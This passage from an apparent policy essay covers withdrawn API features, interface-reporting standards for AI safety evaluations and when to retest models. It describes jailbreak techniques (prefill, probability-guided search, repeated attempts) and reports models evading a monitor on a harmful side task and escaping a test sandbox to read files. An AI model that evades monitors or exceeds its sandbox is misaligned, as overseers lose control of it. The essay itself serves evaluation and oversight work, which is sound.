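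The other features have smaller uses that are significant together. One developer in the thread about GPT-5 had used log probabilities to judge whether answers drawn from a set of documents were reliable, and lost that signal after moving to a newer model. Google's migration advice mentions developers who prefilled replies to suppress introductions or force a data format. Anthropic's history check can break software that summarizes old messages, inserts reminders or changes the available tools during a conversation. Anthropic has built replacements for all three, which reduces the disruption but still leaves developers with work to do.

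Withdrawing these features also harms safety research, in ways that are harder to measure. Outsiders used them to discover emergent misalignment, detect changes to hosted models and study rare situations, all without needing approval in advance. A provider that closes the features reduces the number of people who can find its model's faults.

### The argument that removing prefill raises long-run risk

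An OpenAI employee started the discussion Pola took part in by urging Anthropic to disable partial-turn prefill. The employee wrote that OpenAI had disabled it for safety, even though customers liked the control prefill gave them. The employee hoped all major providers would do the same, because if some held out, the others might give up on safer settings too. The employee was open to the objection that prefill adds little to what other jailbreaks can do.

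One participant disagreed, arguing that companies can put only limited effort into safety and that resisting jailbreaks is worth prioritizing mainly as practice for later, more dangerous models. In this view, removing prefill takes some of that effort but provides little practice, since it doesn't teach a company how to make a model robust. It might therefore reduce direct harm now but increase the risk of catastrophe later. The participant also leaned toward letting the public use models without refusals, but worried that this could set a precedent for models too dangerous to release that way.

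The argument leaves out how losing prefill would itself raise long-run risk. The most plausible way is by preventing research such as AISI's continuation test. But full-turn prefill is enough for much of that research, and selected evaluators can still get partial-turn prefill. The loss mainly affects outsiders who need to stop a current Claude model mid-sentence.

Models have also become more capable since the discussion, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still a natural model to test. The participant accepted that companies would probably need strong protection against jailbreaks once models could give more help with biological weapons. By mid-2025, OpenAI was already treating its ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology. By the participant's reasoning, the case for protecting the strongest models is now stronger, but this doesn't show that removing prefill is the best way to protect them.

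An Anthropic representative said the company kept prefill at the time because it believed its classifiers could withstand it. Pola objected that Anthropic's public challenge to break the classifiers allowed only one prefilled turn, whereas real attackers use hundreds. They disagree about the first premise. If the classifiers catch harmful output however the attacker obtained it, prefill hardly raises V, and withdrawing it inconveniences honest users for almost no benefit. Settling this would require testing the deployed system with and without prefill, using an attacker who adapts to the classifiers.

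### Ways to restrict a feature without closing it

The narrowest remedy changes only the part of a feature that an attack needs. In March 2024, for example, OpenAI kept logit bias but stopped it from altering the log probabilities the API returned. Anthropic has taken a similar approach to distillation, alongside its broader history check. A classifier on Fable 5 can block requests that try to extract the model's reasoning, and the API reports that as the reason for the refusal. These remedies preserve most honest uses, but each protects against a known attack, and a new attack may avoid it.

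Some AI developers give vetted customers access that the public doesn't get. OpenAI's Daybreak program has two tiers for people who defend computer systems. Daybreak Blue provides general-purpose models for work such as reviewing code and analyzing malware. Daybreak Red requires separate approval and provides models trained for tasks such as reproducing an attack in an authorized test. A similar program offers the biology model GPT-6 Rosalind to approved organizations for internal research. Anthropic restricts its Mythos models to participants in Project Glasswing, a program for defensive security work.

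These tiers help people with legitimate work on subjects that the public models refuse to discuss, but they may not replace withdrawn features. OpenAI describes its tiers in terms of models and permitted tasks, and its announcements don't mention log probabilities, prefill or fine-tuning. A researcher studying how models react to inserted text would need a tier defined by what callers can read and write.

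Applying limits account by account spares existing customers from sudden changes. OpenAI let active fine-tuning customers continue for eight months after it closed the service to new ones, and Anthropic exempted older accounts from the history check on four models. But such exemptions make old accounts more valuable to attackers, who may buy or steal them. Anthropic no longer exempts older accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Access through another company can also leave a gap. OpenRouter warns that the check may or may not apply to its customers, depending on which provider serves the request.

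A provider can keep a feature available and monitor it for misuse. When OpenAI launched fine-tuning for GPT-4o, it ran automated safety tests on the tuned models and monitored how customers used them. Astra launched with another kind of monitoring, which checks agents' work for misaligned behavior and can stop a conversation for review. This check runs while the agent works and doesn't hold each action for approval, so an agent may do damage before the check finishes. It also targets the model's misbehavior, which a customer may not have intended, so it can't replace monitoring for hostile customers. Monitoring does have one advantage over withdrawal, because attackers who stay on a hosted service leave evidence and can lose their accounts, whereas the provider can't see what they do if they move to a downloaded model.

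Access for named institutes suits the most powerful features, because a provider can know who is using them and for what. But even a government institute can't count on access from one model to the next. AISI had non-public token probabilities for Mythos 5 but couldn't test Mythos 5.1 before its release. A published commitment would make the fourth premise more credible if it stated which features researchers can get, who qualifies, how long a decision takes and when the provider may end the access. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program lets researchers ask to keep using retired models, which shows that a provider can keep a model available for research after closing it to the public.

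### Who gains and who is left out

Providers benefit most certainly. They have fewer settings to support, and making distillation harder protects their business whether or not it also prevents misuse. The public benefits if withdrawal stops attacks that can't easily be replaced with others, which is most likely on the strongest models. Large institutes and approved security companies lose little as long as they keep their special access.

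Withdrawing a feature mostly shuts out newcomers and outsiders. A graduate student who opens accounts in December 2026 can't start a fine-tuning job at OpenAI. On Opus 5.5, a script that edits the part of a conversation that comes before a block of reasoning will return an error for the student but may run normally for a supervisor with an older account. The student also can't read log probabilities from Astra or prefill a reply on a new Claude or Gemini model, and may not qualify for a program designed for companies and established laboratories.

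Such researchers may be able to answer general questions about language models using open-weight models, but they have to use a particular closed model to learn how it behaves or to check Anthropic's or OpenAI's claims about it. An attacker who wants dangerous information, however, can often switch to an open model without much loss.

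## What an evaluation report should say about the interface it tested

Outsiders who can't repeat a company's safety tests have to judge them from what the company publishes. The main source is usually the system card, a long report released with a new model. Recent cards contain many of the facts readers need about the tested interface, but readers have to find and combine those facts themselves.

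### What system cards disclose

The June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is more than 300 pages long. In the introduction to the alignment chapter, Anthropic explains that it is studying the model itself, not the products built on it, so most of the chapter's tests don't cover Fable 5, the public version. Anthropic discloses in a footnote to the definition of one audit score that customers generally can't use partial-turn prefill. A reader who skips that footnote won't know that the auditors could do something most attackers can't.

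AISI describes its own tests more compactly in the same card. In one sentence, it gives the temperature (1.0) and reasoning effort (extra high) and says that testers could read the model's full reasoning. It also says that it tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5, reran its tests on the released versions of the older models, and used token probabilities that the public can't get. With these details, a reader has most of what they need to compare AISI's access with a customer's.

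In the September card, Anthropic mentions that some audit sessions prefilled Mythos 5.1's hidden reasoning, "a feature not available to commercial users". The same card lists seven possible blind spots of the audit, including long conversations and languages other than English, but not the difference between what auditors and customers can do.

Readers can't tell from the name "Mythos 5.1" which safeguards were on in a given test. The September card first describes the model as having more permissive safeguards than Fable 5.1, and later as having no safeguards. In one comparison, Anthropic ran it with every classifier except those for hacking. All three descriptions may be accurate for the tests they refer to.

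OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra has similar strengths and gaps. It gives results with and without the confirmation policy, so a developer can judge the effect of leaving the policy out. But a developer who wants to copy AISI's sentence about internet access can't tell from the card which kind of message to put it in.

Simula compared Anthropic's June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, partly because they depend on configurations that the public APIs don't offer. It found the practice common across the industry, and credited Anthropic with saying more than OpenAI or Google about competing models and contaminated test data.

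This criticism covers both reproducing and interpreting results, which need different remedies. Outsiders can't reproduce a result from a private configuration unless the company gives them access, but they can interpret it if the company states how that configuration differed from the public one. Anthropic has helped with reproduction by releasing Petri, an open-source tool that runs a smaller audit with public scenarios and simulated users and tools. An outsider running Petri on a new Claude model still can't use partial-turn prefill, so the report should still describe the interface.

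### Testing the bare model and the product

Testing a model without its surrounding classifiers and fallback models measures what safety training has achieved, while testing it with those safeguards on measures the behavior customers encounter. Anthropic ran both kinds of test in June, but the one with safeguards was much smaller.

For this test, Anthropic ran Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 behind the misuse classifiers it was using in early June. The only investigator was the unrestricted version of Opus 4.8 from the main audit, which followed only the audit instructions about misuse and could take at most 50 actions per session. Each model went through about 440 sessions, compared with about 2,900 in the main audit. If scores varied equally in both, this test's margins of error would be about 2.6 times as wide (√(2,900 / 440)).

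Fable 5 was less susceptible to misuse than the other two models overall. However, in over half of its transcripts a classifier passed the conversation to Opus 4.8. The result therefore describes a combination of two models. Let f be the share of conversations that switch to the fallback model, m the rate of harmful outcomes in conversations that don't switch, and k the rate in those that do. Then

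overall rate = (1 − f) × m + f × k

Two very different services can have the same overall rate:

| | Service X | Service Y |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that switch (f) | 55% | 10% |
| Harmful outcomes without a switch (m) | 2% | 4% |
| Harmful outcomes after a switch (k) | 6% | 6% |
| Overall rate | 4.2% | 4.2% |

On Service X, nearly four-fifths of the harmful outcomes happen after a switch to the fallback model, so the provider should work on that model. On Service Y, most come from conversations that stay with the main model. A report that gives only the overall rate hides this difference, so evaluators should publish all three numbers and name the fallback model.

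Anthropic's September card is more specific. When a classifier blocked Fable 5.1, Opus 4.8 took over conversations about hacking, and Opus 5 took over those about biology or AI research. Anthropic tested about 720 sessions per model and found that these switches made behavior slightly worse on several measures, because the fallback models are less well aligned. They are also less capable, so their harmful answers may help an attacker less.

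*The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1 ran on a fallback model. This resembles Service X. An evaluator who tested only the bare model would have missed those attacks.

Safeguards affect capability scores too. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. paddo attributes the gap to harmless tasks triggering safeguards against hacking. In July, some users thought Fable 5 had become less intelligent, until an outside benchmark showed that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. An evaluator who measures capability through the public product can underestimate the model in the same way.

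Sometimes one sentence is enough to connect a test of the product to a test of the underlying model. Andon Labs ran its simulated business on Fable 5, and Anthropic adds in a footnote that no part of the test caused a switch to Opus 4.8, so the results describe both.

Removing safeguards doesn't always reveal a model's full ability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) points out that models with safety measures sometimes score higher than versions without them, and suggests that the extra training used to remove refusals may make a model less capable. Evaluators who test a version trained this way should therefore compare it with the ordinary model on harmless tasks and report any loss in performance.

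### What existing standards ask for

STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, which McCaslin and colleagues developed with advice from 23 experts. It judges how clearly a company reports a test, not how good the test was. Three of its criteria concern how the evaluators ran the model. A report should specify:

- "the exact model version(s) tested"
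- "the safety mitigations active during testing, and any adaptations to elicitation"
- "the elicitation techniques for the test in sufficient detail"

For the first criterion, a company must at least state whether it tested the version it released and whether all safeguards were on. If it tested only other versions, it gets full credit only if it estimates how their capabilities differ from the released model's. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing with and without safeguards.

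The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organizations that test models, has a standard called AEF-1. SecureBio helped write the standard and has published an account of how it applies it. SecureBio asks for a pre-release version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will get, including the tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training. For every test, it discloses which configurations it could use and states when its access was too limited to support a judgment.

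Neither document deals directly with most of the features that give callers extra power:

| Feature | STREAM's checklist | AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | Not named | Not named |
| Logit bias | Not named | Not named |
| Prefilling | Not named, but could count as elicitation | Not named, but could count as a setting |
| System prompt | Not named for the tested model, but could count as elicitation | Not named, but could count as part of the software around the model |
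| Fine-tuning | Not named for the tested model, but could count as elicitation | Covers versions without safety training, not tuning by customers |

STREAM is more demanding about models used as graders. If a model scored the answers, the company should state whether anyone had fine-tuned it. One of the example texts also mentions the grader's system prompt. These details matter at least as much for the model under test.

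The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI says outside evaluators should get "appropriate" access, but doesn't specify what that means in practice. The 2026 proposals described earlier are more specific about what access evaluators should get, but readers of an evaluation report still have to find out what access the evaluators had and whether customers get the same.

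A shared form would also help governments compare results. NAAIMES (2026), a network of AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, wrote in its guidance for outside evaluators that people "need shared ways to understand these systems". If one institute tests with partial-turn prefill and another without it, their attack success rates aren't comparable, even for the same model and requests.

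### A specification for the interface

The form below has 15 fields. Evaluators can fill in most of them from their own settings and a few test requests, but the provider has to supply some facts about safeguards. The last column gives one reason to include each field.

| Field | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | Exact version, and whether customers get the same one | Earlier versions are often less capable |
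| Endpoint | Provider, product or API, and dates of the test | One host may offer fine-tuning when another doesn't |
| Writable roles | Which messages testers wrote, including later system messages | Fable 5.1 passed 60% of self-harm conversations with no system prompt and 94% on claude.ai |
| Editable history | Whether callers can change or invent earlier turns, and what the server checks | Mythos 5 handled invented replies worse than Opus 4.8, though the two were similar on misuse overall |
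| Prefill forms | Partial-turn, full-turn and hidden reasoning, each listed separately | Five prefilled tokens raised one Llama model's attack success rate from near zero to 42.1% |
| Reasoning settings | Effort, whether callers can switch it off, and who can read it | Mythos 5.1 evaded a monitor more often with reasoning off |
| Sampling | Temperature, length limit and number of samples | At temperature 0, a thousand copies of one prompt are little better than one |
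| Token probabilities | How many alternatives the service returns, and whether training reports leak more | Guided search raised the rate on GPT-4 Turbo from 28% to 96% |
| Logit bias | Range, number of tokens, and any effect on returned probabilities | Bias alone can guide a search |
| Tools | Which tools were real, which were simulated, and what they could reach | A flaw in one test environment gave some models an extra option |
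| Fine-tuning | Methods, limits, screening, and who qualifies | Tampering restored a biology score to 66%, while prompts restored it to only 28% |
| Safeguards active | Classifiers, monitoring, bans and fallback models | Safeguards cost Fable 5.1 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench |
| Account tier | Who can get this interface, and after what checks | Anthropic's history check covered new accounts before older ones |
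| Query budget | Attempts per request, money and time | Repeated attempts raised the rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 0.6% to 78% |
| Differences | Every way in which customers get more, less or something else | Only shared features let an attack carry over |

The case for including the reasoning field comes from another Anthropic test, which measured whether models can complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about 22% of attempts with reasoning off and 13% with it on. Publishing only the 13% figure would have understated what the model can do when it doesn't reason first.

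When a model is tested with tools, evaluators should record the version of the test environment as well as what it contained. One of Anthropic's partners let models send code to a compiler outside their sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain them. In one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 used the compiler to read files it should not have been able to access. The partner then found that Fable 5 had done the same. The partner fixed the flaw before testing Opus 5, so a clean result for Opus 5 isn't evidence that the model would have behaved better.

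Tools can also make a model's ability harder to measure. In an exercise with biology experts using Mythos 5.2, teams ran into operational problems that Anthropic attributed partly to its products and tools. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the November card, quotes Anthropic's account. A reader who knows which product the teams used can judge whether an attacker would face the same problems.

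Readers need the query budget to interpret a result of zero successes. As shown earlier, an attack with a 0.3% chance of success per attempt has about a 5% chance of failing 1,000 times in a row. More generally, after n failures the chance of success per attempt could still be about 3/n, or 0.6% after 500 failures. Evaluators should therefore write "no successes in 500 attempts" instead of "the attack doesn't work".

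### A worked example

Suppose a company is about to offer a new model through a public API. An outside team tests it first through a private interface. Both interfaces serve the same weights, and neither offers logit bias or fine-tuning.

| Field | Tested interface | Deployed interface |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | Final version | Final version |
| Endpoint | Private API, October 5–16 | Public API, from October 20 |
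| Writable roles | Opening system prompt, user, assistant and tool messages | The same, plus later system messages |
| Editable history | Yes | Yes |
| Prefill forms | Partial-turn and full-turn | Full-turn only |
| Reasoning settings | Always on, and testers can read it | Callers can switch it off, and see only a summary |
| Sampling | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1 |
| Token probabilities | Top 20 | None |
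| Logit bias | None | None |
| Tools | Simulated web search | Live web search |
| Fine-tuning | None | None |
| Safeguards active | Refusal training only | Refusal training, classifiers, monitoring and bans |
| Account tier | One named team | Anyone who can pay |
| Query budget | 500 attempts per request | No fixed limit |

Unlike customers, the testers could prefill part of the model's turn, see token probabilities and read the full reasoning, and they faced no classifiers. Only customers can add system messages later in a conversation, turn reasoning on or off, use live search and make as many attempts as they can afford.

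The team tries 200 harmful requests. The model answers 6 when the team uses ordinary messages and invented conversation histories, 30 when it uses prompts found by a search guided by token probabilities, and 90 when it uses partial-turn prefill. In a separate test of hazardous biology, where the team uses prefill to get past refusals, the model scores below the company's danger threshold.

The 90 answers obtained with prefill don't give an attack success rate for the public API, because customers can't send those requests. They do show that the model often fails to recover once it has begun to comply. The team should therefore look hard for other ways to get a compliant opening from the public API, first by trying requests with reasoning switched off.

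The other attacks need a second test because the team doesn't know whether the classifiers will stop them. Public callers can send the same 6 conversations and the same 30 prompts, since finding the prompts required token probabilities but using them doesn't. Suppose the team sends them all through the public API, and the classifiers block 4 of the 6 conversations and 24 of the 30 prompts. That leaves 2 requests answered through conversations and 6 through prompts. If no request is in both groups, the total is 8 out of 200, or 4%.

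The team has to repeat the biology test with live web search before it can say that the public version stays below the threshold. The testers had advantages that customers lack, since they had a way past refusals and no classifiers blocked them. But customers have live search, and the model might do better with it than with the simulated search used in the test.

The team's summary might read:

> Attackers can get at least 4% of these requests answered through the public API. We have not tested it with reasoning off, with later system messages or with more than 500 attempts per request, so we can't give an upper limit. The biology result does not yet cover live search.

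A headline figure of 45% would have exaggerated what a member of the public can do with the attacks the team found, but using 3%, from the 6 ordinary conversations alone, would have left out the prompts that still worked.

### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Publishing this form might tell attackers where to concentrate their effort, but the risk is small for most fields. Anyone with an account can send a request to find out whether a service accepts prefill or returns token probabilities, and providers often document this. The form also doesn't require prompts, transcripts or training data.

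Some details are more sensitive, such as exactly what triggers a classifier or how many blocked requests lead to a ban. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that companies leave these details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that party. For the interface form, the institute could confirm that the evaluators tested the deployed classifiers and that the description of the differences is complete.

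Readers should also know when evaluators have left something out. SecureBio withholds hazardous material and protected intellectual property, and says whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions. AI companies can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove results for being unfavorable.

Anthropic tried a weaker form of checking in September. It gave Mythos 5 a draft of the alignment chapter and access to internal discussions, and published the model's review. Mythos 5 wrote that the draft was accurate but that it individually described only one of three related incidents from outside testing. Anthropic replied that it needed third-party approval to describe the other two and considered them less concerning. A company's own model can't replace an independent institute, but without this review readers might not have learned about the omission.

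### Keeping the form short enough to read

A full form for every test would make long cards even longer, so evaluators can describe the standard interface once, label it, and note only the exceptions beside each result. STREAM similarly allows a company to describe model versions once, as long as it labels each test. In the worked example, a note beside the prefill result could read "private API; customers can't use partial-turn prefill".

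Regular readers of system cards often look for changes first. Mowshowitz's review of the Fable 5.2 card explains that, having covered so many cards, "I focus on what is new". A list of changes since the previous card would help such readers, and would have made it easier to notice that auditors could now send system messages mid-conversation.

Evaluators can put the complete form in an appendix and also publish it as a data file, so that outsiders can compare many tests at once. STREAM's template takes three pages, so one more page about the interface is a modest burden. Companies may still find some fields hard to fill in. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, partly to learn which of its recommendations were difficult to follow. The interface form needs a similar trial. Until then, writing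 "unknown" is better than leaving a field blank, because a blank could mean that the feature was off or that nobody checked.

### When to test again

Even a complete form can go out of date quickly. By June 11, two days after the first edition of the Fable 5 card, Anthropic had changed the safeguard against building rival AI models so that it passed the conversation to an Opus model. The earlier version seems to be the one Simula criticized for lowering performance without explicitly telling users. A hidden safeguard like that could spoil a capability test, because the evaluator would unknowingly measure weakened answers. Anthropic recorded the change in a dated list at the front of the card, which would be a good way to record interface changes too.

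A larger change came in August, when Anthropic cut the number of times Fable 5's safeguards blocked biology requests by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Anthropic wanted to stop blocking harmless questions, and the safeguards still covered risky subjects such as virology and toxicology. If all the removed blocks had affected harmless questions, attackers gained nothing. But the June tests with safeguards on can't be used to check this, because they used the old classifiers.

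Evaluators don't have to repeat everything after each change. Suppose a provider adds one feature to interface I, making interface J, and changes nothing else. Every attack on J either uses the new feature or was already possible on I. If W is the success rate of the best attack that uses the new feature, then

V(J, b) = max(V(I, b), W)

An evaluator who searched I thoroughly therefore has to search only for attacks that use the new feature, alone or in combination with older features. When a provider loosens a safeguard, however, V(I, b) may change too. Attacks that failed before may now work, so the evaluator has to search the whole interface again.

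| Change since the test | What to run |
|---|---|
| Callers get a new feature or setting | Attacks that use it, alone and with older features |
| The provider loosens a safeguard or changes the fallback model | Attacks that failed before, then a new search of the whole interface |
| The provider changes the weights | The full set of tests |
| More customers can get a privileged tier | Attacks available to the new customers, under a new threat model |
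| The provider changes a product's system prompt | Safety tests of that product |
| Prices fall or rate limits rise | More attempts with existing attacks |
| The provider withdraws a feature | A request to confirm that it is gone, and past attacks that used it |

Several of these changes can arrive together, as they did in the November release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The models are new, so they need a full set of tests anyway. Anthropic also lowered the price, made the models up to 30% faster than version 5.1, and had recently expanded the programs that give vetted organizations access to Mythos. An attacker can now afford more attempts on the same budget, and more people can use Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. Evaluators who reused their September query budget and threat model would underestimate both the number of attempts an attacker can make and the number of people with access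 to Mythos.

Withdrawing an API feature can't make the best attack stronger if nothing else changes, so an earlier passing result remains valid. But providers often offer a replacement, such as structured output instead of prefill, and the replacement needs its own test.

Providers should announce changes to classifiers and fallback models, since outsiders may not notice them. If a service returns log probabilities, evaluators can cheaply detect changes to the model by monitoring a single token, but this may miss a new classifier. To detect changes in classifiers, they can regularly send a fixed set of harmless questions on sensitive subjects and count how many the service blocks or passes to another model. If it blocked 40 of 200 biology questions in July and only 6 in August, the evaluators would know to repeat the biology tests.
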